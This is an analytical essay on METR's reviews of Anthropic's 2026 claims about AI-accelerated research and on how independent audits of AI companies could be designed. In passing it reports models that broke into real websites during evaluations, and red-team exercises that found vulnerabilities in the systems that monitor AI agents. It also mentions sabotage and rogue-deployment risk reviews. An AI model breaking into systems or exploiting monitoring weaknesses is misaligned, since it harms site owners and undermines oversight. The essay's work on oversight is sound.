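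The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not. METR still reviewed the part on automated research, at Anthropic's invitation.

### METR's review of the August report

METR read the unredacted report and published its review on November 5. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from the private version's figures. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. It added that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

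"Less than a factor of 2" is true of both 1.97 and 1.1, and readers of the public report couldn't tell which was closer to the actual figure. If the old rate was 15 AECI points a year, a doubling would be 30 points and an acceleration of 1.97x would be 29.55, a difference of less than half a point over a year. Versions of what may be the same model can differ by more than that, so a measurement this rough can't distinguish 1.97 from 2.

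Anthropic could reasonably say in August that it had probably not crossed the threshold. A figure of 1.97 can't support a stronger claim, such as that the company was well below the threshold. Anthropic was honest in saying publicly that it was less confident, but it didn't give the number, so readers had little idea how close the call was.

METR's earlier review, of Anthropic's February report, had mostly concerned the opinions of 16 employees. By August Anthropic was arguing from growth rates, which a reviewer with access to the data can recalculate. The disagreement also narrowed considerably. In May METR thought the evidence was inadequate for the conclusion. In November METR and Anthropic had similar views of what had probably happened by July, but disagreed about how the public report had presented it.

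METR has its own incentives. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to and free use of their models, so it has a reason not to offend them. It could also gain attention and support from an alarming result. Its separate assessment found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which is more credible because, according to Mowshowitz, the team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of AI's effect on research have been among the most detailed, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers didn't fully agree with one another.

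METR could check Anthropic's reasoning more thoroughly than the data behind it. It drew on benchmark scores, staffing figures and other records that Anthropic supplied, and on about 15 interviews whose scope the two had agreed beforehand. It worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. If Anthropic has scored one of its unreleased models wrongly, METR's estimate probably contains the same mistake.

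### What Anthropic told investors

Zinner compared what Anthropic said about acceleration in three versions of its prospectus, published in just over two weeks. In the first, dated October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". In the November 2 version, it added that this had happened to it before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the November 10 version, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

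The November 2 admission affects how much weight to give every earlier verdict of "not crossed". If Anthropic has failed to notice an acceleration while it was under way, some of those verdicts may have been wrong when it published them. Anthropic didn't say in the filing which acceleration it had missed.

The last version also dropped the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." Until then, that sentence had covered Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on September 22. That model's system card estimated the acceleration at 1.5x or more, a range that includes a doubling, so the card and the later determination don't conflict.

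Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing about Anthropic, is inclined to believe the prospectus because a false statement in one carries legal risk. That is a good reason to doubt that it contains outright falsehoods, but the same risk encourages companies to warn about too much. Investors may sue over a danger that a company left out, but they rarely have grounds to sue over a disclosed danger that never materialised. Writing that the company "may imminently meet" a threshold therefore carried little legal risk for Anthropic. The November 10 sentence is stronger evidence because it reports a decision that has consequences under Anthropic's policy.

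It's not clear why the wording changed in those eight days. National Law Review notes that a prospectus may be revised because of comments from the financial regulator, new developments in the business or management's choices about disclosure. METR's findings were published in the middle of the period, but Anthropic must already have known them, because it had reviewed the full text to redact it. Once the findings were public, investors could read that the pace had about doubled, which would have made it more awkward to leave this out of the prospectus.

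Two days after Anthropic announced the determination, Zinner could find no mention of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In the filing, Anthropic said that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, had meanwhile said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner observes that both documents can be right, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the research is heading. They can also differ because Mythos 5.2 was only the newest released model, and Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, Model 3 and Model 4, between August and October. Verdicts on released models are a poor way to judge whether a threshold about the pace of research has been met, since a company can truthfully clear every model it releases while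 its internal models make its research much faster.

### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold?

Cotra argued on November 6, four days before the determination, that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold. She had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version, but she relied on its findings that progress at Anthropic had been about twice as fast since October 2025 and that AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast. The policy requires a doubling in the pace of progress and a plausible role for AI, and she thought both conditions were met.

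The full wording is more demanding because it includes a comparison with the fastest rate Anthropic has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. METR compared the past year with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress averaged 15 points a year in that period but ran at 17 over its fastest three generations, then 28.5 points a year is 1.9 times the average but only 1.7 times the fastest rate. Cotra's conclusion holds only if earlier progress was fairly even.

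The policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. METR's central guesses, taken literally, imply that AI is speeding Anthropic up by about 1.7x, which falls short of that requirement.

Cotra argues, for another purpose, that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and this could account for the difference. If Anthropic would now be moving no faster without AI's help than it did before the acceleration, then AI is doubling the pace. A large part of the dispute is therefore whether ideas have become that much harder to find in a single year, and the public evidence doesn't settle it.

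Whether two more conditions are met is also debatable. The threshold concerns AI capabilities in the aggregate, while METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks. The threshold also requires that a continuation of the trend seem *likely* to bring even greater acceleration. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly. METR more cautiously wrote of a "significant risk", having found no bottleneck that would clearly stop it.

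METR's public figures are consistent with the threshold being crossed by October but don't establish that. The word "expect" makes Cotra's case easier to support, because a company whose measured acceleration is 1.9x and rising only has to foresee a little more acceleration.

McCandlish responded for Anthropic on the day METR published. He accepted many of METR's conclusions but left the question of whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold to a report he promised would follow within weeks.

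In its November 10 filing, Anthropic gave its verdict before publishing the analysis behind it, and in the Mythos 5.2 card it also promised more "soon" on overall trends. According to Zinner, the filing did not specify which future models it referred to, how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them, or when. Anthropic had also removed its forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment.

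Cotra and Anthropic agree that the threshold has been met, but for different reasons. Cotra thinks the doubling is already visible, while Anthropic says it expects one. If Cotra is right, the company recognised it late. METR thinks a crossing was already plausible on July 15, 118 days before November 10. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made nearly eight months' worth of ordinary progress in that time without the safeguards its policy attaches to the threshold.

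If Anthropic is right, it acted in time, which is the more comfortable conclusion for the company. It may also be correct, since most of METR's own researchers doubted that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July. But outsiders have to take a private forecast on trust, whereas they can recalculate a growth rate if they have the scores.

### Did the incentives change the verdicts?

Proving that incentives shaped a company's verdict would require something like an internal message in which someone requested a lower number, or two similar bodies of evidence that the company treated differently because one verdict would have been worse for it. The public evidence is circumstantial.

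METR found three slips in Anthropic's risk reports, all of which made the company look further from danger than its evidence warranted. In February, Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a no and left out the word "modest" when describing the survey question. In August, its public report understated the acceleration. If each slip were equally likely to overstate or understate the danger, all three would understate it one time in eight, which isn't very unlikely. METR was also reviewing arguments that the risk was low, and reviewers of such arguments look hardest for excessive optimism.

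A motive can affect a verdict without anyone lying, because the verdict depends heavily on choices that reasonable people make differently. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method. Suppose a company has ten defensible methods, six of which give a figure below 2x. If it picks one at random, it will conclude 60% of the time that it hasn't crossed the 2x threshold. If it tries three and reports the lowest figure, it will reach that conclusion 29 times out of 30, even though every figure it publishes is defensible. We should expect this kind of bias from honest people who prefer a particular answer, though the example is hypothetical and doesn't describe what Anthropic did.

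Some of Anthropic's conduct points the other way. It gave METR the private report that made its public one look too optimistic. Just before asking investors for money, it told them that it had crossed its threshold, when it could have waited for more data. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that on November 30 Amodei disclosed a delay in training the company's next model. The company moved the start from November to January to improve security and the model's alignment, and Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted this.

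Tech Trenches gives the delay little weight because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and only Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough to start. It also notes that the October 26 prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect the model from theft. If that was the same delay, Anthropic chose it at least two weeks before declaring the threshold met, so the declaration can't have caused it.

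It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though some funds had to buy the stock that day because an index provider was adding it. According to UA.News, smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which would make up for some of the lost time. If investors reward a company for caution, a delay is less of a sacrifice than it seems, and weaker evidence that the company puts safety above money. But a six-week delay, if it happened, would still have lost the company some time, whatever its motive.

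Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research to make future models more capable. Safety and security research are exempt. Here too the company decides which research is exempt, and the distinction is unclear because work that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful.

Failing to notice problems may be a bigger danger than self-interest. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during evaluations and broke into real websites, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. It had nothing to gain from missing this. Anthropic admits that it has also missed an acceleration. A company with no motive to say "not crossed" could still say it wrongly because nobody had looked at the right data in time.

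### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has the same conflicting incentives. It has announced an automated research intern and, according to The Indian Express, says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Both claims make the company look successful, but reaching its High threshold for self-improvement could delay a release.

OpenAI defines that threshold by comparison with a mid-career research engineer, but it concerns the total effect on OpenAI's researchers. Agents that each work at the level of an "intern" might therefore still reach it, because several of them working tirelessly might help a researcher as much as one experienced engineer. They might also help less, since people still have to step in so often. OpenAI could test this by asking research managers how many mid-career engineers they would accept in exchange for their agents.

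Outsiders have examined both companies, but on other questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The exercise assessed rogue deployment, the risk that AI agents inside a company start to operate outside its control, so its findings can't confirm or refute any company's verdict on acceleration. It did show that four competitors were willing to take part in the same outside assessment. METR also said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This contrasts sharply with METR's report on Anthropic's pace.

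METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Testing a single model can help show whether it could do a researcher's job, but it provides much less evidence about how fast the company that built it is progressing.

Google DeepMind's acceleration level leaves the most room for a convenient answer, because it gives neither a number for "substantially faster" nor a fixed period for the historical rate. Suppose the company's models improve by 15 points a year for two years and then, with AI's help, by 30 points a year for another two. The new pace is double that of the first two years but only a third faster than the four-year average of 22.5 points. The longer the faster pace lasts, the more it raises the average and the smaller the acceleration looks. Google DeepMind could prevent this by naming the comparison years before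 its next assessment.

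## How independent verification can be designed

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025 and has found errors in the reasoning and the presentation. But METR depends on what Anthropic agrees to show it for information about anything that happens inside the company. Its findings would be harder to dispute if it could choose what to examine and publish the results even if Anthropic objected.

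### What METR could see and publish

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report concerned the risk of sabotage, in which a model secretly works against its developer. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique of it and sample data from earlier tests. METR also interviewed key employees.

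METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its conclusions would depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. It followed up on some of the answers, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. A checklist like this is useful because a company willing to omit an awkward fact may be unwilling to lie about it in writing. The questions can also expose honest mistakes, and in one case they helped Anthropic notice a miscommunication among its staff.

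Anthropic revised its report while METR was reviewing it. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. The revisions improved the report, and readers could see how much had changed because METR published both counts.

METR's later reviews had different terms. The March 2026 entry in this table is METR's (2026) assessment of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

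| Review | What METR saw | What the company could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal critique, test data, staff interviews | Anthropic made small redactions to its own report and asked METR to comment on them publicly |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | The report and other non-public evidence | Anthropic marked five redactions in its report, four of them to protect intellectual property |
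| May 2026, automated research at Anthropic | Non-public material, including the staff survey form | Anthropic could veto publication of the review |
| May 2026, rogue deployment at four companies | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning | Companies could not veto the report, but they approved any non-public information in it and could withdraw without METR saying so |
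| November 2026, pace of progress at Anthropic | Eleven weeks of access to internal data, and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

METR took no payment for any of this. It doesn't seem to need the companies' money, since its *Updates* reports about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months in 2026.

The autumn assessment was the deepest of these reviews but still small. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks, that is roughly half a year of one person's work. The interviews also left out particularly sensitive topics.

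For readers, the most important improvement was that Anthropic gave up its veto. In May, METR (2026) called the company's evidence on automated research inadequate, and Anthropic, to its credit, let it publish. But a veto can distort the public record even if companies rarely use it. Suppose METR writes ten reviews, four of them critical, and companies block two of the critical ones. Readers then see eight reviews, a quarter of them critical instead of two-fifths, and cannot know that any are missing. A right to withdraw silently causes the same problem. Four companies appear in METR's report on rogue deployment, and outsiders could not tell if a fifth had taken part and withdrawn.

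### The cost of the redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on the company's pace of progress, according to Zvi. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish similarly wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and would risk giving others a roadmap, worsening the dangers METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

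This is a good argument for hiding training methods, but a weaker one for hiding totals such as headcount, which would do little to help a competitor train a better model. The argument also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't judge how much of the redacted text it applies to.

METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal.

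Reviewers can make redactions less harmful without revealing the redacted information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In October 2025, Anthropic had also asked METR to judge the scope of the redactions, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. Requiring every reviewer to answer these questions in public would make it harder for a company to use confidentiality to hide an embarrassing number.

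A reviewer who reads both the public and private versions of a document can also warn readers when the public one sounds too confident, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report. In the private version, Anthropic conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

Someone other than METR could also read the full text. Zvi suggests that Congress subpoena it. A second team of researchers could study the same data under the same confidentiality terms and publish only its own estimates of the acceleration and of AI's share. If it estimated 1.3x where METR had estimated 2x, readers would learn how much the result depends on judgement, without competitors learning how Anthropic trains its models.

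None of this helps if the company misleads the reviewer. METR admitted in 2025 that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". A dishonest company could leave a strong internal model off the list it gives the reviewer, or suggest interviewees who have little to say. To make this harder, the reviewer needs complete lists, such as every training run above a certain size or everyone who works on research, and must choose for herself which runs to examine and whom to interview.

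### A better staff survey

An outside organisation could fix most of the faults in Anthropic's staff surveys fairly cheaply. METR recommends some of the changes below, and the others address errors found in surveys and experiments.

| Change | Fault it repairs |
|---|---|
| An outsider runs the survey and gives the company only combined results | Anthropic's staff could be questioned by colleagues about a worrying answer |
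| Respondents give a probability from 0% to 100% | On the Opus 4.6 form, one box covered every chance below 50% |
| The form defines what respondents should estimate | "Productivity" can mean speed, output or value |
| Managers answer as well, about their whole teams | Individuals may not know whether their extra output is useful |
| Usage logs show how long each respondent has used the model | People who had barely used Opus 4.6 may have missed what it could do |
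| Everyone gets the same follow-up | Anthropic went back only to the five people whose answers implied more risk |
| The outsider later checks the forecasts against events | Nobody knew how often things that staff called unlikely went on to happen |

The definition should come first, because the other changes can't make up for a vague question. To assess the model's ability, the form could ask for the probability that the model will complete at least half of a sealed set of week-long research assignments to the standard of an entry-level researcher, by a stated date and with the tools then in use. Graders who don't know whether a person or a model did the work could then settle the question. The question "Could the model replace a junior researcher?" has no such test, since a company may keep its junior researchers for many reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

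To measure how much AI helps staff, the form could use METR's question about how many months last month's work would have taken without AI. Since METR's respondents answered equivalent questions differently, the form should ask for the same quantity in at least two ways. It should also be short, because METR reports that many participants complained of fatigue.

The outsider can check the forecasts with the Brier score. If a respondent gives an event the probability *p*, her penalty is (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Two employees who put the chance of an event at 30% and 1% would get penalties of 0.49 and 0.98, respectively, if it happens, and 0.09 and 0.0001 if it doesn't.

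Respondents can't improve their expected score by shading their answers. If someone really believes that the chance is *q* but writes down *p*, she should expect a penalty of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. An employee who cares about her score therefore does best to write what she thinks, though she may care more about pleasing her employer.

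One event is weak evidence of anyone's judgement, so the survey would need dozens of smaller questions, such as whether the next model will pass a certain test by March. Even then, people who forecast small steps well may be wrong about a sudden acceleration, which they have never seen. METR also wants to survey the same people repeatedly, to compare the gains they predicted with the gains they later report. Repeated surveys would be easier to arrange, but if a respondent exaggerated both times, their predictions would seem accurate.

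Managers may give biased assessments because they have had to defend their teams' spending on AI. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the question was hypothetical and partly because the employer gets most of the benefit. To make people think harder about their answers, METR suggests asking employers instead, and actually taking the tools away for a month with some probability.

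An AI company could ask its research managers how many extra people would make up for a month without AI, after telling them that a lottery will then pick a few teams to go without it. The company could also measure how those teams' output compares with the rest. A team that is truly 12 times as productive with AI would lose eleven-twelfths of its output for the month, so a company that reports a 12x gain but doesn't much mind running the experiment may not believe its own figure.

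Random assignment could also show how familiarity with a model affects respondents' ratings. A company could give a new model to a randomly chosen half of the respondents two weeks before the others and survey everyone on the same day. If the first group rated the model much higher, the others probably hadn't had time to discover what it could do, although enthusiasm might explain some of the difference. Usage logs alone can't separate these effects from the tendency of people who like a model to use it more.

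As a follow-up, the outsider would ask everyone to explain the question in their own words, let them change their answers, and publish both the original and revised results.

### Measures an outsider could check

Companies also have records that don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. Four are closely related to the pace of research. The third column lists the records an auditor would probably want, some of which are routine in financial audits.

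| Measure | What it could reveal | Records to check it against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount | Whether progress has sped up without more people | Payroll and contracts | Job titles don't show who works on what |
| Compute distribution | How much computing power goes to training, experiments and internal AI agents | Logs of jobs on the company's chips, invoices from cloud providers | The company decides how to label each job |
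| Capital share | Whether research spending is moving from people to machines | Accounts, invoices and payroll | Chip prices and staff share awards also affect it |
| Researcher time | Which parts of the work people still do | Calendars, code records, time-tracking software | Thinking and reading leave little trace |

Chan and colleagues consider the first three relatively straightforward for a company to track and researcher time somewhat harder. An outsider would find headcount the easiest to verify and researcher time by far the hardest. But researcher time is also the measure that would most improve existing estimates. For example, Kwa's estimate of the gain from AI coding ranges from 1.9x to 4.3x, depending on how much time researchers used to spend writing code.

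Capital share can rise even if AI does none of the research, so it needs careful interpretation. If a company spends $4 billion on computing power for research and $1 billion on researchers, its capital share is 80%. If it then doubles its spending on computing power and keeps the same staff, the share rises to about 89%.

In Greenblatt's equation, if the exponents are fixed, a company that spends efficiently always divides its money between labour and compute in the same proportion, however productive AI makes its staff. A rise in compute's share of spending would therefore suggest that the exponents have changed, as one would expect if machines had taken over work that people used to do. But the share may also rise because the company has a lot of investors' money and spends it on chips, so the measure is only informative alongside headcount and researcher time.

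Anthropic already collects much of this data and showed it to METR in autumn. The next reviewer could compare the figures with payroll records and invoices. Public companies must also have their annual accounts audited, though the accounts may not separate the computing power used for research from that used to serve customers.

Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share them only with auditors or key government officials. They also recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Publishing only totals would protect secrets, but it could hide a sharp acceleration at one company. If one of four equally large companies doubles its pace and the others don't change, the average rises by only a quarter. The government would therefore need to look at each company's numbers, even if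 it published only the total.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Capabilities research moving twice as fast is less worrying if safeguards are also being developed twice as fast. None of the four measures in the table can show whether safety research has sped up as much unless the company reports results for safety teams separately.

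### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires many industrial plants to have their pollution audited once a year, and the plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system on 473 plants over two years.

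The researchers left about half of the plants under the old rules. For the other half, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors then repeated some of the measurements without warning, which the researchers call back-checks. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report of compliance.

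The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. But it shows that professional auditors can get nearly everything wrong in their clients' favour, and that changing their incentives can correct most of these errors within two years.

Unlike the auditors under Gujarat's old system, METR doesn't take money from the companies it reviews. Paying reviewers centrally would fix a problem that METR doesn't have, though commercial auditors would have it if they entered the field. METR does depend on the companies for access, and a company that dislikes one review can invite a friendlier reviewer next time, or none. Having an independent body assign the reviewer would remove that choice.

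Back-checks would be useful right away. Suppose Anthropic supplies 20 benchmark scores and a second team reruns five of the tests, chosen at random. If five of the 20 scores are wrong, the team has an 81% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one is wrong, the chance is 25%. The newest models' scores affect the estimated acceleration most, so the team should always recheck those and choose only the rest at random.

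The false readings just under the limit in Gujarat also suggest checking whether companies repeatedly report figures slightly below their thresholds. One estimate of 1.97x against a threshold of 2x is not evidence of manipulation, but a pattern of such estimates across several companies would be.

The comparison has serious limits. An inspector can check an auditor's report by putting a probe into the chimney, but no instrument measures how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI. Back-checks can catch wrong scores and headcounts, but two honest reviewers could still disagree about AI's share of the acceleration.

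Very few organisations could do this work. Choosing at random between two or three reviewers wouldn't change much, and each additional reviewer that holds a company's secrets gives thieves another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a company could reasonably cite such incidents when refusing access.

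The regulator in Gujarat could punish polluters once it had accurate readings. An accurate report on acceleration may change very little if only the company's own executives can act on it.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). METR's autumn assessment was separate and had begun earlier, but McCandlish said it illustrated well why such evaluators are a good idea.

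METR has already tried placing staff at AI companies for short periods. In March 2026, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking parts of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. These exercises tested security rather than the pace of research, but they show that one or two outsiders can, within weeks, find problems a company has missed.

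Evaluators could measure acceleration better with permanent access than through occasional reviews. METR finished its work on October 29, so its estimate covers progress up to that month. If Anthropic's next model is far better, METR will learn this only when the company tells it. An evaluator who sees the scores of unfinished models could warn of an acceleration before the training run ends. This matters because Anthropic has admitted to noticing an acceleration too late.

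Evaluators who work inside a company for a year also make friends there and may start to see things the way the company does. A contract can limit this by requiring that evaluators rotate and that they publish their main conclusions on set dates, whatever they find. It should also let them say publicly when the company has refused a request or ended the arrangement. Without such terms, an embedded evaluator may be able to tell the public less than METR could in autumn, despite knowing more.

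In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit can justify, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They think companies can't replace audits by publishing more, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and need experts to interpret them.

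METR admits that developers could game its reviews, so the reviews fall well short of the top level on this scale, however much data METR sees. Labeling every review with its level would help readers, who might otherwise assume that "unprecedented access" also means protection against deception.

### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire an auditor, and a company could comply by disclosing that outside evaluators were hardly involved.

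The act is more helpful on redactions, because a company that removes trade secrets from these documents must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The act also requires companies to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. These summaries matter for acceleration because the model that speeds up research most may be one the company never releases.

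The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on outside testing. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot because there are so few qualified evaluators.

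Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand access to the model and its source code. An evaluator with these powers wouldn't need to be invited, as METR does. But testing a model shows what it can do, and neither the California act nor the EU rules set a test for how fast a company's research is speeding up. To apply Anthropic's threshold, a regulator would also need the scores of earlier internal models and the records of staff and computing power that METR saw in autumn.
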